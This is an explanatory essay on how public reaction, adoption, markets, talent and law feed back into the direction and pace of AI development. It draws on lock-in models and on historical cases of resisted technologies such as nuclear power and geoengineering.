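# How public reaction and adoption shape the development of AI

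## What does it mean to treat adoption as feedback?

AI companies decide what to build next partly based on what happened to their earlier products. Suppose a firm releases a chatbot. In the first week, its staff check how many people return for a second day and how users rate individual answers. After a few months, they know how much revenue the product brings in. Complaints arrive, perhaps followed by a lawsuit from a publisher, and later a legislature writes rules on what chatbots may tell children. Any of these can change the firm's decisions about which behaviors to train out of the next version, how many chips to order, or whether to launch in a given country.

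A feedback signal is information or resources that flow from users and society back to developers and alter their next decision. To treat adoption as feedback is to claim that the public's response to AI is one of the causes of what AI becomes. For small matters, such as a chatbot's tone, hardly anyone would dispute this. Whether it also holds for large ones, such as whether a kind of system gets built at all and how soon, is much less clear. (The phrase "human-AI feedback loop" also names a different subject, the way AI outputs alter individual users' judgement, which is not the meaning here.)

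### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

An invention is the first working version of an idea, such as the first language model that could hold a conversation. Innovation turns an invention into something people can use or buy, as when a firm put the model on a website for a monthly price. Adoption is the decision of people or organisations to start using a technology, and how intensively they use it. A law office that drafts letters with the model has adopted it. Diffusion is the technology's wider spread, including the changes it needs in organisations, laws and habits, such as the office's new routine for checking those letters and the court's new rule on machine-written filings. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use these distinctions to argue that AI will change the economy slowly.

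Inventions can wait a very long time for anyone to adopt them. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) cites the steam engine that Hero of Alexandria devised in antiquity, long before steam drove a mill. But a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and Heilbroner notes that Watt and Boulton had trouble fitting piston to cylinder. The wheel in pre-Columbian America is a better example of people ignoring a useful machine. According to *Technocalvinism*, by Workshop Labs co-founder Drago, the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and never on carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the llamas' backs. Some places also had roads, including a raised causeway more than sixty miles long that the Maya built.

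Researchers often measure adoption by counting. For example, *Technological Change and the International System* plots growth in units per person for twenty technologies from 1820 to 2009, using more than 90,000 observations. Counting works less well for chatbots than for machines that do roughly the same work wherever they are used. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month and a programmer who uses it all day each count as one user, although the programmer sends the firm far more data and probably more money.

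### Reinforcing and dampening loops

In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more of the same change. For example, a firm earns money from a chatbot, spends it on improving the chatbot, and then earns more. In a dampening loop, a change causes a reaction that reduces it. More users mean more cases of harm, which lead to restrictions that limit use.

A reinforcing loop does not by itself mean runaway growth. Suppose an extra $100 of revenue pays for improvements that bring in another $80, which pays for improvements that bring in $64, and so on. The extra revenue levels off at a total of $500. In general, if each round is *g* times the size of the one before, and *g* is between 0 and 1, the total is the first change divided by (1 − *g*). If *g* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, stops it.

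The same formula covers a simple dampening loop, where *g* is negative. If every 100 new users generate enough bad press to drive away 50, and the smaller user base then generates less bad press, the sum runs 100 − 50 + 25 − 12.5 + … and settles near 67, so the bad press reduces the growth without cancelling it.

Real developers face both kinds of feedback at once, and the loops also run through their competitors. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that history is more than the sum of everyone's efforts. He said a push in one direction can set off a weaker, equal or stronger counter-push, and at other times the system amplifies the original push. One of his examples is the recovery of Germany and Japan, whose economies returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of the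 Second World War. In the chatbot case, the firm might withdraw its product out of caution and see its users sign up with a rival the same week, which would leave the industry almost unchanged.

### Direction and pace

People who discuss public influence on AI often make two claims together. The first is that public reactions change the direction of development, meaning which systems get built and with what properties. The second is that they change its pace, meaning how fast capabilities improve.

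Evidence of a change in the direction of AI development is not evidence of a change in its pace, or vice versa. If users complain that a chatbot flatters them and the firm trains the flattery out, the direction changes a little, but the next version may still arrive on schedule. If revenue doubles and the firm buys twice the compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI models), the pace may well change while the product's character stays the same. Some reactions affect both. A law that requires months of testing before release delays a system and probably alters it too. A change of direction can also change the pace later. If programmers turn out to be the best-paying customers, the firm will concentrate on making its models better at writing code, which could speed up its own research because much of that work is coding.

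### How a reaction reaches developers

Public anger or enthusiasm affects a developer only when it takes the form of something the developer needs or must obey. This happens through five main channels.

| Channel | What reaches the developer | A decision it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Product data | Ratings, conversation logs, return visits | Which behaviour to train in or out of the next version |
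| Money | Subscriptions, business contracts, investment | How much compute to buy |
| Physical inputs | Land, electricity and building permits, or the refusal of them | Where to put data centres, and how soon |
| Talent | Researchers and engineers who join, decline or resign | Which projects have enough skilled people |
| Law | Court judgments, bans, duties, subsidies | What to release, where, and with which safeguards |

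These forms of feedback differ in speed, scope, and who can use them. Ratings come in within hours, but only users can supply them. A statute may take years, but people who have never opened the chatbot can campaign for it. A town that refuses a permit for a data center can block construction at that site but has no say over what the models do.

Talent is the easiest channel to overlook. Drago argues that money does not reliably produce progress in AI because so few people can advance the most capable systems. He cites a researcher who refused a billion-dollar offer from Meta and, by his account, accepted only after Meta reportedly added another half billion. If he is right, an engineer who turns down a job withholds skills that the firm cannot easily buy elsewhere. This gives researchers a good deal of influence for now, but they will have less if AI systems take over more of the research.

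Several channels can affect one technology at once. Heilbroner's example is the manufacture of goods from interchangeable parts, which began in France and then, independently, in England. It did not take hold in either country, for lack of government interest or market demand. The same idea succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition to obstruct it.

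### Exit and voice

Users who dislike a chatbot can cancel their subscription or complain. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called the first response exit and the second voice. A drop in subscriptions is hard for the firm to ignore, but it doesn't show why users left. A thousand cancellations could mean that the price is too high, that the answers are too preachy, or that a competitor has a better product. A complaint gives the reason, but the firm can read it and do nothing. The firm is most likely to act on a complaint when it believes the user could leave.

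Customers in a market with few sellers have nowhere else to go, which gives them a reason to complain but also gives the firm a reason to ignore them. *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2016) models voice as part of a relational contract, an unwritten understanding that holds because both sides value their future dealings. The model predicts that voice is more likely to emerge in concentrated markets. A handful of firms make the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. If the prediction carries over to this market, users may complain loudly without cancelling their subscriptions, and a steady subscriber count would be poor evidence that they are content.

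Many of the people who react to AI have nothing to exit from. A household beside a planned data centre has no subscription to cancel, and neither does an illustrator whose pictures were used as training data without her consent. They can only use voice, through councils, courts and campaigns. The encyclopedia entry *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* includes the objection to Hirschman's scheme that some responses are neither exit nor voice. For example, an office worker whose manager insists on the chatbot may open it once each morning, do the job the old way, and still appear in the firm's data as an active user.

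### Does technology follow its own course?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to the result. The economist Heilbroner defended it carefully, citing three observations. Inventors in different places often arrive at the same thing at the same time. Advances mostly come in small steps; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. Scientists can roughly predict what technology will be able to do decades ahead, even if they cannot give dates. He thought this pattern arose because technology is constrained by what people know and by what they can make, which depends on many industries reaching a suitable level together. He did not call this proof, and he recommended a "soft determinism" about the effects of machines on social relations.

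Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply a bolder version of this argument to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites, whoever happens to be working on them. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his coauthors also infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. On this view, people can delay a technology that offers a large and quick advantage, but they will eventually adopt it.

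Technological determinism requires some force that makes people adopt new technology, and Dafoe argues that this force is rivalry. He responded to the old saying that technology only opens a door by arguing that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group may refuse a useful machine, but if a neighbour adopts it and grows richer or better armed, the group must eventually adopt it too or fall behind.

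The opposing view holds that society shapes technology. Scholars who study the history of particular machines, including those in the school called the social construction of technology, find rival designs, dead ends and people making choices. Household refrigerators, for example, run on electric motors rather than natural gas, which MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes to the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago. There is also a moral worry that people who hear often enough that a technology is bound to come will stop asking for a different one, and that those who build it can disclaim responsibility.

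Dafoe began his doctorate in a department that held this view, and scholars there told him that determinism was a straw man. He thinks the two camps were asking different questions. Close study of designers and users can explain why the bicycle looks as it does, but it is poorly suited to explaining why transport has become faster over many centuries. That seems right, and it means a public reaction can greatly affect one product or one decade without changing the long-term trend.

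Even the determinists leave more room for feedback than their titles suggest. Heilbroner holds only that the sequence of stages is fixed, and accepts that the direction of technical advance depends partly on social policy and on the rewards a society offers. Barnett and colleagues deny that people can choose the destination but accept that barriers slow progress toward it. Drago makes fun of their essay for ending with an advertisement for engineers, since an inevitable outcome should need no recruits. The joke is not quite fair, because a firm may believe that somebody will build a technology and still want to be first. But a firm that hires people to hasten automation is admitting that engineers' choices affect when it comes.

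### When has a reaction redirected a technology?

Plenty of public reaction changes nothing. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses "AI could wipe out the working class", an October 2025 video lecture by US senator Bernie Sanders, and asks which warnings lead to concerted action. Answering that question requires a standard for success. By a strict standard, a reaction has redirected a technology only if it changed a decision and the work did not simply move elsewhere or resume later.

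The first part requires evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the chatbot firm drops a feature a week after a protest. If its engineers had already planned to drop it because few people used it, the protest did not change the outcome. A plan written before the protest would help show whether this was the case, and so would evidence of what a similar firm did without a protest. The firm's own explanation afterwards is weaker evidence, because the firm may want to appear responsive or avoid encouraging another protest.

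Barnett and colleagues give examples for the second part of the test. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad, and industries developed elsewhere in Europe and in the United States. In the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in back door for the authorities. Both efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. The British and US policies changed decisions, but they fail the test because the work continued elsewhere. So far, this has not happened with human cloning. Barnett and colleagues call it an apparent counterexample, but add that only about a generation has passed since cloning became feasible and that any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear.

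If a firm stops training a model for three months and then finishes it unchanged, the pause hasn't changed the direction of AI development. It has slowed development only if the most capable model anyone has built also arrives later than it would have. If a competitor reaches the same level on the original date, the pause has moved the lead to that competitor without changing the pace.

Drago's best objection to the determinists also applies here. No observation can refute a claim that something will come eventually, because its defenders can always ask for more time. He also accuses them of judging a technology's importance by what became of it, so that they count anything society held back as not decisive. The test therefore needs a time limit, and people should set both the limit and their view of the technology's importance before they know the outcome. A sensible limit depends on what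 someone wants to know. A reaction that delays a system until 2040 changes the answer for a person deciding how to prepare for AI in 2030, even if a historian in 2200 would barely notice the delay.

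## Why would users steer a technology at all?

Determinists hold that inventions depend only on what people know and can make. If they are right, users might speed up or slow down a technology, but they would have little influence on its design. Four theories from the second half of the twentieth century give users a larger role. The theories differ on what that role is, and each faces a serious objection.

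### The bicycle and its riders

In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. But the rider sat nearly above the axle and could pitch over the handlebars if the wheel struck a stone. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* names several groups with a view of this machine, among them its producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling. The young riders saw a "Macho machine" whose danger was part of the appeal, while others saw an "Unsafe machine".

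In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) based a general theory on this kind of disagreement. They define a relevant social group as a set of people who attach the same meaning to an object. An object has interpretive flexibility when different groups attach different meanings to it. Engineers then cannot simply look for the best design, because the groups want them to solve different problems. A bicycle racer wanted a bigger front wheel. Someone afraid of falling wanted a lower saddle, or a chain to the rear wheel so that neither wheel had to be large. Klein and Kleinman conclude in *The Social Construction of Technology* that whatever design results could have been different.

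The method comes from the sociology of science, where some sociologists had begun to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. They looked for social causes of the belief in N-rays, a radiation that turned out not to exist, and also of the belief in X-rays, rather than explaining the latter by the fact that X-rays exist. A historian who treats machines the same way cannot explain the success of the modern bicycle by saying that it was better. The historian has to find out whom it was better for and how that group got its way.

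Arguments over a design end in closure, when the groups regard the problem as solved and stop asking for alternatives. Sometimes persuasion is enough. Makers of modified high-wheelers advertised them as safe, which could settle the matter for buyers whether or not riders fell less often. A group sometimes also accepts a design because it solves a different problem from the one its inventor had in mind. John Boyd Dunlop offered the air tyre in 1888 as a cure for vibration. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes from UMSL, few people liked it at first because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and racing cyclists were not concerned about vibration. But it also turned out to be faster, which won the racers over. After 1898 cyclists took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

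Most of these riders never designed a bicycle. They influenced the design by deciding which problems were worth a maker's trouble.

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner complained that followers of this approach study how a technology comes about but neglect what it then does to people. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant, and what happens to people who have no voice but must live with the result. The second complaint applies because researchers identify the relevant groups by looking for people who mention the object. Air tyres needed rubber, for example, and in the 1890s agents of the Congo Free State forced villagers to gather wild rubber for a growing world market. Those villagers suffered far more from the tyre than any cyclist did, but they had no part in the argument over vibration and speed.

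Other critics raised the question of power. Stewart Russell, whose critique STS Infrastructures summarises, argued that an explanation must show what groups can do about an object as well as what they think of it. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, also doubted that the theory deals adequately with conflict between groups. These criticisms seem right, because Pinch and Bijker explain why users can pull a design in several directions, but their theory gives little help in predicting which group will win.

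### Demand and experience

One answer is that inventors work on what buyers will pay for. The economist Jacob Schmookler defended a version of this view in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He compared counts of American patents with investment in the industries that would use the inventions. Patents on railway equipment rose and fell with purchases of that equipment, usually after a delay. If inventors had only followed the progress of science, there would be no obvious reason for their patents to track sales.

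Schmookler's explanation was that a larger market makes an improvement more profitable. An invention that saves a railway $10 a year on each wagon is worth $10,000 a year in a market of 1,000 wagons and $1 million a year in a market of 100,000, although it may cost the same to invent. On this view, which economists call demand-pull, the public directs inventors through its spending, even if nobody complains.

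By the late 1970s, a series of other studies appeared to confirm that demand leads innovation. David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg re-examined them in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979) and found that researchers had used "demand" too loosely. To an economist, demand means how much people will buy at each price. Some of the studies counted almost any need that an innovator had noticed, including production problems inside the innovator's own firm. People have endless needs, so a researcher can find one behind every successful invention, but that need does not explain why the invention came when it did. Patients wanted a cure for bacterial infections for centuries before anyone could make an antibiotic.

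Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that innovation needs both demand and technical opportunity. Attempts to measure how far technology depends on basic science had been inconclusive too, and Pinch and Bijker describe them as "rather frustrating". If Mowery and Rosenberg are right, users have real but limited influence. Their spending can draw engineers towards one of several nearly feasible technologies, but it cannot reliably produce something nobody yet knows how to make.

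Users also supply knowledge. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), Rosenberg distinguished the learning that happens in a factory, as workers get better at making a product, from "learning by using", which begins after the sale. His main example was aircraft. A manufacturer can test an engine for months but cannot fully reproduce years of take-offs, bad weather and corrosion. Airlines that flew the early jets learned how their engines wore and could then allow more flying hours between overhauls, which made the same aircraft cheaper to run. Manufacturers also used lessons from service to change the design. Once engineers knew how an aircraft performed in use, they could lengthen the body and fit more seats. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist Arthur (1983), gives the further example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly after real designs had been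 flown.

How much use the learning requires is less clear. A few airlines with good maintenance records may teach a manufacturer more than thousands of private pilots, and developers of self-driving cars face a similar question about test fleets. Also, when a product improves as its sales grow, the sales may have caused the improvement, the improvement may have caused the sales, or laboratory research may have caused both. Arthur mentions a weaker version of the idea, in which adoption only raises the chance that someone will improve the technology. That is easier to believe than a fixed amount of progress per user.

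### How early adopters can settle a contest

When two rival technologies both improve with use, early users may decide which one survives. Arthur modelled this in the 1983 working paper and in a published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The article has more than 13,000 citations. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page credits it with showing that economists could expect markets to choose the best technology only under certain conditions.

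Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time and choose whichever gives them the higher payoff at that moment. They keep it afterwards. The payoff has two parts, the person's own preference and a bonus for every earlier adopter of the same technology. There are two equally large groups, R and S, and the next arrival is equally likely to come from either. Write *n*A and *n*B for the numbers who have already chosen each technology, and suppose the payoffs are these:

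| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Group R | 10 + *n*A | 8 + *n*B |
| Group S | 8 + *n*A | 10 + *n*B |

At first, members of R choose A and members of S choose B. A member of S will switch to A when 8 + *n*A is greater than 10 + *n*B, which means that A must lead by more than two adopters. Members of R will switch to B when B leads by more than two. Anyone who faces a tie takes their own favourite. One possible sequence runs as follows:

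| Arrival | Group | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 9 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |

The sixth person would have chosen B if the two had been equally popular, but chooses A because of its lead. The result is lock-in, in which everyone who arrives later also chooses A and adds to its lead.

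The order of arrival can matter more than what people want. With three members of R and three of S, all six people choose A if the members of R arrive first, and B if the members of S do. Until lock-in, A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each adopter, with equal probability. Lock-in takes nine adopters on average. A single extra adopter of A at the start raises A's chance of winning from one half to two thirds. Arthur calls such chance differences "small events", meaning circumstances too minor for an observer's model to include.

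The technology that wins may also be the worse choice. Suppose all users are alike, and technology A gives each user 10 points plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A, while B gives 8 points plus 2 for each earlier adopter of B. The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 8, and so does everyone afterwards. The first ten users receive 145 points in total. They would have received 170 if all ten had chosen B, but the first two would have had to accept fewer points so that later users could get more.

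After lock-in, a tax or subsidy has to be large to have any effect. When A leads by three in the original example, a subsidy on B of slightly more than 1 point would get the next member of S to choose B. Ten adopters later, A leads by 13 and the subsidy would have to exceed 11 points. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance is on "a razor-edge", since a subsidy large enough to bring back the loser may drive out the winner.

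These results depend on the bonus. Hydroelectric power works the opposite way, because the best dam sites go first and each new dam tends to cost more. When popularity makes a technology less attractive this way, people turn to its rival and the two share the market. They can also share it if the gains from use run out before either has won. Arthur simplified further by assuming that nobody owns the technologies or sets prices strategically, and that people don't consider what others will choose later. If people do consider later choices, he thinks the instability probably gets worse, because a belief that one standard will win can make it win.

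Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows why the bonus exists. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a railway benefits more from a gauge when more of the lines it connects with use that gauge. According to a review of Douglas Puffert's history of gauges, quoted in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010), the railway builders involved understood this feedback and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred.

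Arthur thought something similar had happened to the car. Around 1900, steam and petrol cars were both serious options. Petrol seems to have gained its lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead of steam cars. Manufacturers then put their effort into petrol. Arthur cites engineering studies suggesting that a fully developed steam car might have been as good or better, though he advises caution about such claims. Cowan (1990) makes a similar argument about the light-water reactor in *Nuclear Power Reactors*. The US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily, which gave it a long head start when a civilian market appeared. Cowan considers it inferior to other designs.

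The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. August Dvorak's rival layout of 1932 never caught on, although Arthur repeats a report that it was 35% faster.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. They cite three ergonomic studies that found an advantage for Dvorak of between 2.3% and 6.2%. The Independent Institute adds that Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, ran the US Navy experiments that favoured it. A 1956 US government study found that QWERTY typists were about as fast as Dvorak typists, or faster.

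Liebowitz and Margolis also have a broader objection, about what counts as a mistake. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* uses the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats to separate three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that the formats were equally good and an early lead decided between them, which harms nobody. The second is that Beta later proved better, but buyers could not have known this, so their choice was reasonable at the time. The third is that people could have recognised and achieved a better outcome, but did not. Only the third implies that the market failed. If switching would cost more than it is worth, staying with the old format is sensible. They think such failures are rare, because anyone who sees a large loss has a reason to organise a way out of it.

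This considerably weakens QWERTY as an example of inefficiency, but it does much less to weaken the idea that users steer technology. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often have lasting effects. A group may also care a great deal which way a technology goes, even if an economist would rate the two results equally. Even if VHS and Beta were equally good, early buyers decided which one everybody else used.

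### Control comes too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem for a society that wants to prevent harm. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they do not know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in economic and social life that controlling it is expensive and slow. This is the Collingridge dilemma. He illustrated the early stage with a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which treated the dust that cars raised from untarred roads as a leading problem. Its members could hardly have foreseen city smog or suburbs that people can reach only by car.

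The second half of the dilemma resembles Arthur's lock-in, but it affects more than later buyers' choices. Once most people drive, families buy houses far from their work, shops move to the edge of town, and rail companies close lines. A city that then wants fewer cars has to change all of these, and many residents who dislike the traffic will oppose the remedy. A society that relied heavily on AI could face the same difficulty. Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect errors, keep alternatives available, and prefer technologies that are easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

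The main objection is that people sometimes recognise a technology's harms early, and can sometimes change course late. Leaded petrol is an example of both. Public-health experts warned about it at a conference called by the US Surgeon General in 1925, when it had only recently gone on sale, but they lacked the power to stop it. The US government began to phase it out half a century later, and succeeded even though most American cars had been running on it for decades. The dilemma is more useful if it claims only that delay usually makes it harder to change course, which leaves open whether people will do so.

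### When a reaction has most effect

Together, the four theories predict that public reaction will have the most effect after people have used a technology enough to know its flaws, but before its rivals disappear and other institutions come to depend on it.

Arthur's model suggests that users don't have to react at the very start to influence which technology wins. In the example with groups R and S, one additional person who insists on B lowers A's chance of winning by one sixth, whether A is level or already ahead by two. This effect doesn't shrink while the contest is open. But once A leads by 13, it would take eleven such people in a row just to reopen the contest. Waiting to learn more can therefore be worthwhile, but nobody can be sure how long the contest will stay open. Simulations in *Backing the Wrong Horse* support the conjecture that stronger learning effects bring lock-in sooner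 and make an inferior winner more likely. If so, users would have the least time to react effectively to technologies that improve most quickly with use.

A late reaction can still change a technology in smaller ways. Airlines could not replace the jet with a different kind of aircraft, but they continued to influence new models. If the theories are right, early reactions should affect which kind of system survives, and later ones should mainly affect its features, unless a new generation of the technology brings back real alternatives. Mowery and Rosenberg's argument about technical opportunity implies that even an early reaction may only delay a technology that has no feasible alternative.

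Users can also respond to a technology sooner than bystanders can. A buyer notices a bad product within days and can buy from someone else. People who never bought it may feel its effects only after millions of others have bought it. Households on once-quiet roads, for example, had good reason to object to cars only after traffic had grown, and by then many of their neighbours were driving to work.

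## When has public reaction redirected earlier technologies?

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, has collected cases of technologies that somebody had a strong reason to pursue but did not. A case qualifies for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* if an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. A firm that drops a product because it fears lawsuits would not qualify, since the firm itself would pay the damages.

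AI Impacts looks for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching published work. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has written case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials of vaccines. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists about a dozen plausible cases that it has not investigated, including airships and fracking.

### Nuclear power

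*Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger's study of nuclear power, compares four countries, including France and Italy. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a large reactor programme without public or parliamentary debate. Protests achieved little, and France came to generate about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each. Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident.

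In Germany, local opposition to a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl grew into national organisations and the Green Party. Nobody began building a new reactor in the country after 1982. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government faced mass protests and decided to close the remaining reactors, the last of which shut in April 2023.

Opponents of nuclear power in the United States won locally, though never in a national vote. In 1964, for example, protests led a utility to cancel a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Regulators then made the safety rules steadily stricter, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Since 1978, American builders have started and finished only two reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

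To estimate what the United States gave up, Heninger supposes that different regulation could make nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. Moving a fifth of that, or 800 million megawatt-hours, from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. For Germany, he cites Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who estimated that closing half the country's reactors added $1.6 billion in operating expenses, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths each year, against a yearly benefit of $0.2 billion from less waste and a lower risk of accidents.

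How much the public caused the decline of American nuclear power is disputed, because reactors were also expensive. Two statistical studies connect politics with the expense. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) uses licensing records to show that scrutiny of the industry intensified around 1970. Plants waited 9% longer for permission to operate where state government involvement in licensing was one standard deviation higher. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that reactors cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Higher wages in those states are unlikely to explain the difference, because they should have made coal plants more expensive too.

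Opposition may also have raised the cost of nuclear plants indirectly, because building fewer of them gave the industry less practice. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) explains that the cost of early reactors followed the usual learning curve, falling by a constant fraction with each doubling of total capacity. If that fraction were 20%, a plant that cost $100 million would cost about $51 million after three doublings, but $80 million if protests and rules limited the industry to one.

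Studies of reactor costs are more mixed. Arnulf Grubler found in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (2010) that costs also rose in France, despite standard designs, stable regulation and a government that could largely ignore protesters. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase in American costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. Regulation may also have caused some of the soft costs, since crews are still paid while they wait for an inspector or redo approved work. But the French experience suggests that American reactors probably would not have kept getting cheaper without public opposition.

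Competition from cheap gas and wind also mattered. Heninger calculates that if American builders could match South Korean construction costs, which are a quarter of their own, nuclear electricity would cost about $60 per megawatt-hour. He quotes estimates by the bank Lazard of $44–73 for natural gas and $26–54 for onshore wind, although wind power is not always available. Even if reactors had been much cheaper, American utilities would have had little financial reason to choose them over gas in recent years.

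Accidents don't fully explain nuclear power's slowdown either. The drought in new American reactor construction began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Chernobyl did have an effect, however. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper, reports that the growth of nuclear power fell sharply after Chernobyl, especially in democracies. In the United States, fossil-fuel interests donated more to congressional candidates after the accident, and their donations became strongly associated with votes against nuclear bills. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) finds that the slowdown in democracies was larger where fossil reserves were large, and that it kept older, less safe plants running for longer. Public fear may have had so much effect partly because the fossil-fuel industry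 had money to spend on opposing nuclear power too.

Ordinary voters mattered too. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compares Swedish municipalities and finds that people in areas with more Chernobyl fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party, even after adjusting for their earlier views on nuclear power.

The best evidence for the power of public opposition comes from Germany and Italy, because their governments closed existing nuclear plants. High construction costs cannot explain the closures, since the owners had already paid them. In the United States, nuclear power was already expensive, and opposition probably made plants slower and more expensive to build. Gas then made nuclear power unattractive.

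Heinberg (2026) concedes in *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End* that far more Americans approve of nuclear energy now than a decade or two ago. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, AI companies hope to get five to fifty gigawatts of additional power from nuclear energy by 2028.

### Geoengineering and vaccine trials

Opponents of geoengineering have mostly prevented the tests that would show whether it works, whereas opponents of nuclear power mostly fought over a working technology. The usual proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger estimates that this would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and benefit the world by $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single large country would gain only around $10 billion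 a year, so it would have a much weaker reason to act than the worldwide figure suggests.

Climate scientists were the first to restrain geoengineering. Until 2006 they treated publishing on it as taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Korzekwa infers that scientists have unusual influence over a technology at an early stage, because their communities are small and policymakers defer to them. According to Heninger, most climate scientists still oppose geoengineering, which makes public funding for experiments hard to get.

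Campaigners also target particular experiments. The forum essay *Efficacy of AI Activism* describes two. In September 2011 the British project SPICE postponed a test, partly because its staff expected environmental groups to object, and cancelled it the following year. Its lead scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest, since some of the engineers had applied for a patent on a balloon. The Harvard project SCoPEx planned to fly equipment over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard cancel the flight, and the project's advisory committee soon put it on hold. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

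The research may still resume. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments, and Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present the idea as an emergency remedy. No country has used geoengineering, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because the worst warming lies ahead and the particles would act within months or years, so governments can wait. The lack of experiments is better evidence, because governments that might want the technology later have a reason to test it now.

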